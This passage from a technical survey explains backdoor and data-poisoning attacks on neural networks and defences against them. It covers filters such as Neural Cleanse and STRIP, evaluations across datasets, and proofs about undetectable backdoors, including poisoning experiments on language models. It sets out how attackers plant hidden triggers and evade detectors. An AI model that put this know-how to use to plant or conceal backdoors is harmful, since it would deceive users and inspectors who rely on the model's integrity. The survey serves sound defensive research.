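The difference in learning speed is a less reliable clue than the first results suggested. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) correctly objects that it appears mainly early in training, and later methods avoid relying on one early measurement. The paper also objects that Li and colleagues did not consider different types of attack. This is only partly fair, since they plotted nine attacks separately and noted that two of them slowed the effect down.

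One solution is to make the backdoor stronger in order to find it. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, argue that a network learns a backdoor more easily than it learns ordinary images, so a deliberately backdoored network should be a better guide than a clean one. Their method, HARVEY, first trains a network on all the data and takes the half that it has learned best as suspects. It then trains a second network on the suspects and makes it unlearn the rest. The score for each image is

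C(1 − p),

where p is the probability that this network gives to the image's label and C is a constant. An image remains a suspect if its score is below C/2, which means that p is above one half. The best-learned half of the suspects becomes the training set for the next round.

After about ten rounds, the network has learned little except the backdoor. By then it predicts the target class so readily that most clean images of that class are also flagged as suspicious. HARVEY recovers them using the network from the first round, which still recognises some ordinary features. It then trains the final model only on images it has classified as clean. Zhao and Wressnegger report that the most successful of six attacks worked less than 2% of the time against this defence. Most of the attacks poisoned 10% of the data.

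The same researchers later turned the problem round. If a dataset is large, the defender does not need to find every clean image, only enough of them to train a good model. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, select images about which the network stays uncertain. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

H(x) = −Σ p_c log p_c, summing over the classes c.

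The entropy is 0.06 if the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.69 if it gives them 0.5 each. Poisoned images quickly reach low entropy. Many clean images do too by the end of training, and selecting on entropy from a single late epoch often let many poisoned images through. The method therefore rescales the entropies to range from 0 to 1 in each epoch and averages them over many epochs, so that an image with low entropy early in training keeps a low score.

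The average was still not enough for stealthier attacks such as WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. So in each epoch, the defender also retrains the network on the uncertain images with softened labels, which give the labelled class less than full probability. This keeps the network's confidence on them low and widens the gap between them and the poisoned images. Zhao and Wressnegger report that the method stopped every attack they tried, with accuracy and training time comparable to ordinary training on clean data. However, it discards easy clean images along with the poisoned ones, which could matter for rare classes.

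*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) changes the network rather than the training data. It adds a branch that provides a simpler path from input to label during training. In early epochs, this branch learns the backdoor and a little ordinary knowledge, and the defender removes the branch afterwards. The method needs no additional data and also applies to fine-tuning an existing model.

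### Small perturbations throughout the training set

Attackers can also shift every pixel of the training images slightly, as they do with inputs to a finished model. These images are called "unlearnable examples" because a network trained on them performs badly on ordinary pictures. Their inventors meant to protect people who post photographs online but don't want anyone to train on them. The perturbations typically stay within 8/255 per pixel, too little to see, but they predict the label so well that the network learns them instead of the content. A user who tests on a held-out part of the same dataset will see excellent accuracy and won't suspect tampering.

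Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, used this regularity to detect them. In the simplest case, the attacker draws one random pattern per class, which moves each pixel value up or down by η, and adds it to every image of that class. A linear model can use the patterns as templates, because many tiny shifts add up, just as they do when an attacker fools a linear model. For N images with d values each and C classes, Zhu and colleagues prove that a linear model can separate the classes perfectly with probability at least

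1 − NC(2e^(−dη²/18) + e^(−d/32)).

The theorem gives no useful bound for the datasets in their experiments. With 50,000 images, ten classes and η = 8/255, the bound is negative unless each image has at least about 250,000 values, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Even so, a linear model made from the ten patterns correctly classified 49,963 of the 50,000 poisoned images.

The defender tests a dataset by training a very simple network on it, and declares it poisoned if the network's accuracy on the training images exceeds 70%. The table shows these accuracies in per cent. Error-minimising perturbations make images too easy to learn from, and error-maximising perturbations resemble those in ordinary adversarial examples.

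| Training data | CIFAR-10, linear | CIFAR-10, two layers | CIFAR-100, linear | CIFAR-100, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.5 | 57.3 | 31.7 | 26.5 |
| Random pattern per class | 100.0 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 84.2 |
| Error-minimising | 99.99 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 83.9 |
| Error-maximising | 82.5 | 97.5 | 37.4 | 83.3 |
| Robust error-minimising | 78.5 | 99.4 | 40.3 | 89.9 |

The linear model missed the last two kinds on CIFAR-100, while the two-layer network detected every kind in the table. A third layer would spoil the test, because the network could then fit clean images too. In a second test, Zhu and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from every pixel value in the training images, which ruins the pictures but hardly affects the perturbations. A network trained on the shifted images correctly classified 98% to 100% of unshifted poisoned CIFAR-10 images, compared with 49% of clean ones.

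The 70% threshold comes from only three clean datasets, all hard for simple networks. The test would probably flag clean MNIST as poisoned, since even a linear model can classify most handwritten digits. Heavy data augmentation, such as random cropping and colour changes, also hides the difference between clean and poisoned data. With it, the two-layer network scored 27% on both clean and error-minimising CIFAR-10 images. A defender can turn augmentation off for the test, then turn it back on to make the poisoned data usable for training. Augmentation combined with some adversarial noise raised accuracy on clean test images from 10% to 88% after training on error-minimising perturbations.

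### Picking out the altered images

Both tests judge a dataset as a whole. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, tried to find the individual images in a mixed dataset. Like Li and colleagues, they used the fact that networks learn the altered images first. Their method repeats the following steps:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train a network briefly on one of them.
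2. Apply it to the other half. Images that it gets wrong are probably clean, since it has had time to learn only the perturbations.
3. Move those images to a duplicate set of classes, so that a clean image with label 2 out of ten now has label 12. In later rounds, the network learns to send clean images to the duplicates, and the difference grows.

Partway through, a network is trained only on the images that still have their original labels. Any moved image that it classifies correctly is returned to that group. The process ends when a round moves fewer than 2% of the images, and the images that still have their original labels count as poisoned.

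Yu and colleagues summarise the results as the average of two error rates. Their figures add up only if one rate is the share of flagged images that were clean, and the other the share of passed images that were poisoned. From these one can work out how many of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images the method caught:

| Perturbation | Caught when 20% are poisoned | Caught at 40% | Caught at 80% | Clean images wrongly flagged at 80% |
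|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 58% | 83% | 95% | under 1% |
| Error-minimising | 18% | 72% | over 99% | 9% |
| Linearly separable patterns | 7% | 52% | 98% | 13% |
| Robust error-minimising | about 2% | 58% | 98% | 38% |
| Autoregressive | under 3% | under 1% | 98% | 82% |

The published average of 11.4% for error-minimising perturbations at a 20% share therefore makes the result look much better than it was. The method failed at every share on autoregressive perturbations, in which each value depends on its neighbours. At an 80% share, it caught nearly all of them, but only by flagging most of the clean images too. No linear rule separates these perturbations by class, so they give a model less of a shortcut to learn.

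Yu and colleagues point out that a small share of unlearnable images does little harm, which makes the misses at 20% less serious. Even at 80%, a network trained on the mixture without a defence averaged 87.5% accuracy on clean test images. Cleaning the flagged images with a diffusion model raised this to 90.6%, while cleaning every image lowered it to 85.9%.

### When the assumptions fail

None of these methods requires access to the attack, but the defender has to assume something about how much of the data is poisoned. Spectral Signatures requires an upper bound on the number of poisoned images. If the defender expects at most 250 in a class and there are 500, the filter removes 375 images and leaves at least 125 poisoned ones, which is more than some attacks require. Anti-Backdoor Learning doesn't require an upper bound, but it needs enough poisoned images to fill the 1% of the data that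 it isolates. Li and colleagues tried six attacks at different poisoned shares, and four of them succeeded almost every time with 0.5% of the data poisoned. At that share, at least half of the isolated images would be clean. Detecting unlearnable examples requires a much larger poisoned share. The shifted-pixel test recognised all five perturbations that Zhu and colleagues tried when 60% of the data was poisoned, but only two of them at 40%.

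The defender also has to assume that poisoned examples leave a trace, and an attacker can weaken it. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) describes poisoned images that look like the target class, have the correct label, and don't contain the trigger, so a person who checks the data sees nothing wrong. The attacker makes each one by slightly adjusting an image's pixels until a pretrained network represents it in nearly the same way as a picture from another class, the source class, with the trigger on it. In the paper's main experiment, the victim downloaded that network and retrained its last layer to tell the two classes apart. The resulting classifier was 98% accurate on clean images, but only 44% accurate on source-class images once the attacker added the trigger.

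Saha and colleagues ran Spectral Signatures on these poisons and specified which class to search. In each of ten pairs of classes, the target class held 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, and the filter removed 135 images. It caught 55 poisoned images in one pair, eight in another and none in the remaining eight pairs. Removing 135 images at random would have caught 15 poisoned ones on average, so the filter did worse than chance in nine of the ten pairs. The poisoned images in those pairs must have been closer to the class average along v than many of the clean ones.

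The way the victim trained the classifier probably explains part of this. Spectral Signatures relies on training to amplify the trigger, but here all the layers that produce the representation stayed frozen, and the network had never been trained on images with the trigger. Retraining three layers instead of one weakened the attack, raising accuracy on images with the trigger from 50% to 65%. A victim who trains from scratch is therefore harder to attack this way, but may still be vulnerable to other attacks on the same assumption. Qi and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls only a small part of the training data can suppress the separation between clean and poisoned representations and still keep the backdoor effective.

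The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds that filters such as Spectral Signatures work against many poisons with visible patches and wrong labels, but not against an attacker who edits the finished weights. Such a backdoor can also survive further training. The defender then has to watch for the trigger when the model is in use or inspect the weights, though cryptographic results limit what inspection can find.

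## One backdoor inspected at four points

Suppose a company buys 50,000 labelled pictures to train an image classifier. Each picture is 32 pixels square and has one of ten labels. An attacker has taken 250 pictures from the nine classes other than "truck", put a 4 × 4 pixel white square in the bottom right corner of each, and labelled them "truck". The poisoned pictures make up 0.5% of the data and about 5% of the truck class. Tran and colleagues used the same number of poisoned pictures to plant working backdoors in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

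### The data and the training run

Before training, the defender has all 250 poisoned pictures but doesn't know which they are. Someone who looks at 100 pictures chosen at random has a 39% chance of seeing at least one poisoned picture, and with 1,000 pictures the chance is over 99%. A picture of a frog with a white corner and the label "truck" would give this attack away, but the person looking might miss a fainter trigger or a clean-label attack.

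Most automatic methods first train a network on the data, as Spectral Signatures does to obtain learned representations. Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025), in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, instead train a network so simple that it can learn a small pattern but very little about trucks. For each class, they take the 20 pictures that this network classifies most confidently and find the pixel that most affects its answers. They flag the class as suspect if that pixel's influence is distributed differently in the pictures of the class that the network classifies least confidently.

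The trigger should consist of pixels that strongly affect the network and hardly vary among the 20 pictures. In the example, those are the corner pixels. The defender pastes the recovered pattern onto pictures from other classes, checks that the network classifies them as trucks, and then trains a small detector to find the pattern in the rest of the data.

The method needs no clean data. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a single target class, its F1 score averaged 99.3% for opaque triggers. The attack in the example is 20 times smaller, and Aseervatham and colleagues did not test attacks of that size. Their method failed completely on Tiny ImageNet when the attacker poisoned every class with triggers that were 90% transparent.

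After an alarm, the defender can remove the suspicious pictures, retrain, and ask the supplier where they came from.

A defender who runs the training can also see how quickly the network learns each picture. Anti-Backdoor Learning uses this speed to pick out suspicious pictures, then makes the network unlearn them. The defender could also stop the run and clean the data. A company that pays somebody else to train the model has neither option.

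### Reconstructing the trigger from the finished model

A customer who downloads the trained classifier may never see the training data. The classifier works well on ordinary pictures, and the customer knows neither the trigger nor the target class. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) searches for both. A few white pixels are enough to make the backdoored network label every frog, ship and cat a "truck", while a clean network should need a large change to the pictures.

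The search adds a candidate trigger to a picture x with the formula

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

Here Δ gives the trigger's colours, and the mask m gives its opacity at each pixel, from 0 (the picture stays as it was) to 1 (the trigger replaces it). The method works as follows:

1. Pick a class t. Using clean pictures, find the m and Δ that minimise loss(t, f(x′)) + λ Σ m, where f is the classifier. The first term makes the trigger work and the second keeps it small. The search adjusts the weight λ so that the trigger sends over 99% of the pictures to class t.
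2. Repeat this for every class, and record the size of each mask, Σ m.
3. Find the median size, and then the median distance of the sizes from it, called the median absolute deviation (MAD).
4. Compute an anomaly index for each class, |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD). Flag any class whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

Suppose the nine clean classes need masks of 50, 58, 64, 70, 74, 80, 86, 94 and 104 pixels, and "truck" needs only 12. The median of the ten sizes is 72 and the MAD is 14. The index for "truck" is 60 / 20.8 = 2.9, so the defender flags it. The next smallest mask has an index of 1.1.

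The factor 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) concludes that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to contain a backdoor. This misreads the 95%, which is the share of ordinary values that lie within that distance of the median in either direction. If clean models had ten classes with independent, normally distributed mask sizes, about one model in five would have at least one class flagged.

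In a model with 1,283 classes, the rule would flag about 29 clean classes by chance. Wang and colleagues got 23 false flags in a backdoored face-recognition model of that size but none in its clean counterpart, so the normal distribution is only a rough guide. The highest index was above 3 in each of six backdoored models and below 2 in each of their clean counterparts. Four of the backdoored models were trained on data with 10% to 20% of the images poisoned, far more than in the example.

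The reconstructed trigger can differ from the attacker's in size and location. For a traffic-sign classifier, the attacker's trigger was a 16-pixel square, and the reconstruction was a mask of 14.7 pixels in the same place. The other two infected models came from an earlier method, the Trojan attack, which designs the trigger to activate particular neurons. For one of them, the attacker's trigger covered 3,481 pixels, and the reconstruction was a mask of 311 pixels in a different part of the picture.

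The defender needs clean labelled pictures and the model's weights, but no training data or attack examples. A published comparison by the designers of STRIP, described below, lists Neural Cleanse as "black-box" because it does not need access to the inner neurons. But its search follows gradients, so it requires model access in the sense used here.

### Repairing the model

A customer who finds a backdoor can discard the model. If no replacement is available, Wang and colleagues offer three ways to keep using it:

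- Filter the inputs. The defender finds the neurons that the reconstructed trigger activates most and rejects inputs that activate them strongly. At a false positive rate of 5%, the filter missed less than 2% of triggered inputs for the four models with poisoned data, but 4.3% and 28.5% for the two Trojan models.
- Prune neurons. Switching off 30% of the neurons in one layer of the traffic-sign classifier reduced the attack's success from 97% to nearly zero and cost five percentage points of accuracy. In one Trojan model, the same amount of pruning cut the success of the reconstructed trigger to 10%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87% of the time.
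- Unlearn the trigger. The defender adds the reconstructed trigger to some clean pictures, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model on them briefly. This reduced the attack's success to at most 6.7% in all six models. Further training on clean pictures alone left the backdoors from poisoned data working more than 93% of the time.

An attacker can defeat the search for an outlier by using a large trigger. On traffic signs, the search missed square triggers larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture. It also worked less well once more than eight of the 43 classes had their own backdoors, because small masks were no longer unusual. If the trigger works only on pictures from one class, such as frogs, the defender has to search every pair of source and target classes, which takes 90 searches in the example instead of ten. *Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that the optimisation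 can also get stuck before it finds the trigger.

### Overlaying each input with other pictures

A customer who rents the classifier may have no access to its weights and can only submit pictures and read the class probabilities. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector for this situation. It blends each incoming picture separately with each of N clean pictures and submits the blends to the classifier. The prediction for a blend of a frog and a ship is usually uncertain. But if the frog picture has the white square in its corner, the classifier keeps predicting "truck" whatever the other picture shows.

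For blend n, let y_ni be the probability of class i. The score is the average entropy,

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ y_ni log₂ y_ni,

and STRIP rejects the picture if H is at or below a threshold. The table works through an invented example with three blends, although Gao and colleagues normally used 100.

| Overlaid picture | Probabilities for a clean frog | Entropy | Probabilities for a frog with the trigger | Entropy |
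|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | frog 0.50, ship 0.50 | 1.00 | truck 0.99, frog 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Cat | frog 0.70, cat 0.20, dog 0.10 | 1.16 | truck 0.995, cat 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Plane | frog 0.90, bird 0.10 | 0.47 | truck 0.999, plane 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Average (H) | | 0.88 | | 0.05 |

The threshold is based on the scores of clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, with one of the triggers, these scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Gao and colleagues assumed a normal distribution and set the threshold at 0.28 for a false positive rate of 1%. The frog with the trigger scores well below the threshold.

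The formula for the score H measures how unsure the classifier is about each blend, although Gao and colleagues describe it as measuring how much the predicted class varies between blends. If the classifier labelled three blends of a clean picture "ship", "cat" and "plane", each with 99% confidence, H would be only 0.08 and STRIP would reject the picture. Computing the entropy of the probabilities averaged across blends would avoid this. The flaw seems to matter little on the small pictures in the tests, where blends of clean images usually confuse the classifier.

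At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP missed none of 2,000 triggered inputs in each test on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. On MNIST, where the attacker had poisoned 600 of 50,000 images, it missed 1.85% of inputs with a small square trigger. It also caught a cartoon trigger that covered the whole picture, a kind that Neural Cleanse tends to miss. But when *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted STRIP to time-series forecasting models, STRIP's AUC was only between 0.30 and 0.52.

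Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs and added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6. A customer who pays for each query would pay 11 times as much, because each blend is a separate query.

After an alarm, the customer can reject the input but should also save a copy. It may contain the attacker's actual trigger, which Neural Cleanse can only approximate. Pasting the suspicious part onto other pictures would show whether the model classifies them as trucks too. If one input in 1,000 has the trigger and the false positive rate is 1%, only about one alarm in 11 will be real.

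STRIP assumes that the trigger works on any picture. Gao and colleagues also planted a backdoor that worked 98% of the time on pictures from seven chosen classes and under 20% of the time on two others. Clean and triggered pictures still scored differently, but a defender without triggered examples could not reliably tell them apart.

An attacker who knows about STRIP can also train the network to give uncertain answers to blends that contain the trigger. When Gao and colleagues tried this, the attack worked 99.95% of the time, and the scores of clean and triggered pictures looked alike. However, the scores of clean pictures rose above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, which a defender could notice. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) removed most of that clue by keeping both sets of scores close to their normal distribution, which reduced accuracy somewhat.

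### An adversarial example at the same points

Now suppose the company's data is clean, but an attacker uses PGD to alter one picture of a frog so that the finished classifier labels it a truck. Inspecting the data and the training run would reveal nothing, because the attack happens after training. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), a survey organised by stage, accordingly treats backdoors as the main threat to a finished model and places the detection of adversarial inputs at inference.

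This model has no planted fault, but Neural Cleanse may still raise an alarm. *Pick your Poison* describes a reconstructed trigger that worked almost perfectly for a class that nobody had poisoned. For CIFAR-10, the pattern looked like an airplane, so "airplane" was a fairly reasonable answer for a picture with the pattern pasted onto it. Such an alarm reveals a real weakness, a universal perturbation, but is not evidence of tampering.

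STRIP would probably accept the altered frog. PGD fits its changes to one picture, and their effect depends on the rest of that picture. Blending the altered frog equally with a ship halves every change, for example from 8/255 to 4/255, and mixes in the ship's pixels. The classifier's prediction should then be about as uncertain as it would be for a clean frog blended the same way. STRIP could catch an adversarial example whose pattern overrides the rest of the picture, such as a strong universal perturbation or an adversarial patch. That alarm would correctly flag the input, but it would not show that the model contained a backdoor.

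Many scores for adversarial examples are based on the opposite symptom to STRIP's. STRIP rejects an input if blending changes the prediction too little, while feature squeezing rejects one if simplifying it changes the prediction too much. An input whose white square survives the simplification would pass feature squeezing, so a defender worried about both attacks needs both tests. Even with both tests in place, an attacker can combine the two attacks. Abbasi and colleagues describe AdvTrojan, a backdoor that takes effect only when the input also contains an adversarial perturbation, and report that it can bypass defences that treat the two threats separately.

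### How well researchers test backdoor defences

The tests described so far mostly used small images and simple triggers, as is typical of the field. In *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. The most common attacks were BadNets and Blend, both from 2017. Only about 5% of the papers gave running times. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers almost never test against attackers who know the defence, but by their own count about 58% of the defences considered such an attacker.

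Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments with three datasets, four network designs, five attacks and about 15 defences. One setting used the same numbers as the example, with 0.5% of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images poisoned. With Spectral Signatures, the attacks succeeded 41% of the time on average, and clean accuracy was 54%. Neural attention distillation, which repairs a finished model by fine-tuning it, did somewhat better, with 32% attack success and 65% clean accuracy. Another defence, AIBD, stopped every attack, but clean accuracy was only 3.5%.

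These figures don't predict results for the example, because CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class, so 250 poisoned images with one label would make up a third of that class instead of 5%. Abad and colleagues also used each defence's default settings, and they acknowledge that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. Still, a defender who doesn't know the attack has little basis for choosing better settings.

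Results on one dataset were a poor guide to results on another. On ImageNet-1K, only Meta-Sift, which works on the data before training, both stopped the attacks and kept the models useful, with clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. But on CIFAR-100 at the 0.5% rate, it reduced clean accuracy to 13%. For more than half of the defences, attack success rates varied widely across ten runs of the same experiment. In a separate test, detectors for finished models, including Neural Cleanse, found successful BadNets attacks but missed successful attacks by Narcissus, a clean-label attack.

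### What each defence requires

A defender's access often determines which methods are possible. Nguyen and colleagues compared 13 defences on this basis and found that methods for repairing finished models typically need extra clean data, while those used at inference slow down every prediction. Two of the 13, fine-pruning and TeCo, are useful comparisons with the methods above. Fine-pruning removes neurons that contribute little on clean inputs, without first checking for a backdoor. TeCo checks how consistently a model's predictions withstand different corruptions of an input.

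The last two rows of the table are detectors of adversarial examples.

| Stage | Defence | Attack access | Model access | Clean data needed | Training data needed | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data before training | Spectral Signatures | No | Yes, to a network trained on the data | No | Yes | Remove images and retrain |
| Data before training | Variance-based defence | No | Yes, to small networks trained on the data | No | Yes | Remove images and retrain; examine the recovered trigger |
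| Training run | Anti-Backdoor Learning | No | Yes, with control of training | No | Yes | Unlearn the isolated images |
| Finished model | Neural Cleanse | No | Yes | Yes, with labels | No | Discard the model, filter inputs, prune or unlearn |
| Finished model | Fine-pruning | No | Yes | Yes | No | Repair without an alarm |
| Each input in use | STRIP | No | No, only output probabilities | Yes | No | Reject and keep the input; inspect the model |
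| Each input in use | TeCo | No | No, only predictions | No | No | Reject the input; inspect the model |
| Each input in use | Feature squeezing | No | No, only output probabilities | Yes | No | Reject the input |
| Each input in use | Known-attack detector | Yes | Depends on the design | Yes | No | Reject the input |

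## What has been proved about detecting backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can deliver a classifier with a backdoor that no efficient test can find, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as cryptographers believe. The defences described so far look for particular traces, such as a separate cluster of representations or an unusually small trigger. A better defence might find some of the backdoors they miss, but no efficient defence could find one of this kind.

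In the paper's example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back, but the company could still sell applicants a service that tells them how to change the last few digits of the requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan.

### Computational indistinguishability

The theorem compares an honest training algorithm with a dishonest one, which produces a classifier and a secret key for using its backdoor. An inspector receives a classifier from one of the two algorithms and either flags it or passes it. The inspector's advantage is

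| Pr[flag a backdoored classifier] − Pr[flag a clean classifier] |,

which is the gap between the true and false positive rates. The two kinds of classifier are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient inspector has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that, as n grows, the advantage eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on. An inspector who flags 5% of clean classifiers would then flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones, and the area under the ROC curve would be about 0.5.

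Tramèr's theorem holds regardless of computing time, but this definition covers only efficient inspectors. It also describes what happens as n grows, so it gives no figure for a particular network. The definition compares models rather than inputs, so a backdoor may be undetectable in this sense even if a deployed detector can flag the inputs that trigger it as unusual.

### Inspectors with queries and inspectors with weights

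A customer who rents a classifier can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can hide a backdoor from such a customer in any classifier, whatever the training procedure. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without the trainer's secret key, the customer cannot efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. Seeing other people's triggered inputs does not help the customer make new ones. But someone who reads the weights may well see that the trainer has added something.

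The result for inspectors who have the weights, the architecture and the training data covers far fewer models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. In one kind, the hidden units compute cosines, and the proof assumes that lattice problems, the basis of much post-quantum cryptography, are hard to solve. In the other, they are ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and the proof assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern hidden in random data, is hard. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the inspector's advantage for the ReLU networks shrinks towards zero but is not negligible in the strict sense.

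In both cases the trainer can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers, so a client who verifies every step of the training would still miss the backdoor. The client could prevent this tampering by supplying the random numbers, or by having several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. These defenses work for a client who already has a training procedure and is only renting computers. If the client is also paying for the trainer's expertise, there is no agreed computation to verify.

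The theorem also limits what anyone can certify about robustness. Suppose a training algorithm produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, and a trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in them. The backdoored classifier has an adversarial example near every input, but no efficient inspector can tell it from the robust one. Conversely, if a defender can efficiently certify honest classifiers from their weights, as with the certified defences described earlier, certification would fail on a backdoored classifier whose triggers lie within the perturbation budget, and that failure would expose the backdoor.

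### A stronger guarantee for deeper networks

An undetectable backdoor does not always give the trainer an advantage over other attackers. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), an attacker without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples for the cosine networks that are at least as strong as those the key provides.

Their own July 2026 theorem fixes this for a class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values into m, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. Under these conditions, no inspector, even with unlimited computing time, has an advantage of more than about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses 10,000 values into 100, this limit is 0.1, so a test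 with a 5% false positive rate would catch at most about 15% of backdoored networks.

Unlike the others in this report, this backdoor lets the trainer find pairs of distant inputs to which the network gives almost the same output, which could produce a false match in a security system. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find pairs with outputs anywhere near as close. The theorem does not cover the many image classifiers whose first layer is trained.

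### What a data poisoner cannot do

All of these attackers control the training, or at least its random numbers. The attacker in the earlier example controlled nothing but 250 of the 50,000 pictures. Because Spectral Signatures had worked well, Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that poisoning would usually be detectable, but they did not prove it. Later attackers learned to suppress the separation that the Spectral Signatures filter relies on.

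In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved a different limit on poisoners. A rule V decides whether an input x contains the trigger, with V(x) = 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The rule might look for a particular word or a style of writing. Someone who has seen many signed messages still cannot forge a digital signature, and Kaneko asked whether a poisoner could install a rule that defenders likewise could not work out from many examples.

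The answer is no, and the argument is short. Suppose that a training procedure can turn m labelled examples of V into a model whose backdoor works. A defender with m such examples can run the same procedure and watch which inputs set off the backdoor in the resulting model. That model is a reconstruction of V, and its error rate is

ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0],

where ε₁ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fails, and ε₀ is the share of ordinary inputs on which it goes off. If these are 10% and 4%, and half the inputs are triggered, the reconstruction is wrong 7% of the time. So if efficient algorithms can learn a rule from examples, the defender needs no more examples than the attacker used. If they cannot learn it, poisoning cannot install it.

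Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, the trigger was present if the number in one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the easy rule on new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate even though the position was secret. On the hard rule, both sides scored about 50%, which is chance, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

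The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The rule affects training only through the labels. The poisoner may choose which kinds of input to use, but the backdoor must operate on inputs of the same kind, and the network's design, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on the rule. This excludes attacks such as Saha and colleagues', which adjust the pixels of correctly labelled images to suit the trigger.
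- The defender has the model's weights and knows the training procedure.
- The defender has representative examples, correctly labelled as triggered or not.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet. Suppose the trigger is a string of 20 random letters and the backdoor responds to nothing else. Anyone who sees a few triggered inputs can spot the string, but a defender who can only query the model would have to find it among about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities. Kaneko states that the theorem is about reconstructing the rule, not about detecting or removing a backdoor. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a poisoner can plant a backdoor that is undetectable in the 2022 sense.

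Someone screening a training set has all of the attacker's examples but does not know which they are. If a filter finds some of them, the theorem is a reason to train a classifier on those and use it to look for the rest, since cryptography does not prevent this. The classifier may still fail, because the filter may find fewer examples than the attacker used, and those it finds are likely to be the most conspicuous, not a representative sample.

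One of Kaneko's experiments measured how many more examples a defender needs when none are labelled at the start. The trigger consisted of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. The defender used an existing search method to propose likely triggers, then labelled inputs by whether they set off the backdoor. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than when working from the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

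Kaneko contrasts these results with work by Paul Christiano and colleagues on flagging triggered inputs as they arrive. In their setting the attacker chooses the backdoored function directly, and so has more freedom than an attacker who poisons training data. Efficient defence is possible if the function comes from a class that efficient algorithms can learn. Under a strong cryptographic assumption, efficient defence is impossible for the class of all functions computable by moderate-size circuits.

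### Undetectability in modern networks

In May 2026, two groups tried to extend undetectable backdoors to image classifiers used in practice. In both groups' work, the attacker edits the weights of a trained network before delivering it, so Kaneko's theorem does not apply.

Eggen and colleagues worked with ResNet18, a convolutional network, and the Vision Transformer. A network that can tell two classes apart must represent the difference somewhere in its activations, and their backdoor exploits that difference instead of adding a new pattern. Detecting the backdoor means deciding whether a strong pattern in the weights came from training or from an attacker. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that no practical test can decide this reliably, but they have no proof, because nobody has a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed. They also assume that the inspector cannot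 train clean networks for comparison.

The experiments support the conjecture less strongly than Eggen and colleagues suggest. The table shows the percentage of images from one class that the trigger sent to the attacker's target class, for four of the 16 combinations they tested. "Clipping" caps the largest weights, and "noise" adds small random changes to the weights. Neither was allowed to reduce ordinary accuracy by more than 5%.

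| Network and classes | Clean network | Backdoored | After clipping | After noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 19 | 96 | 73 | 89 |
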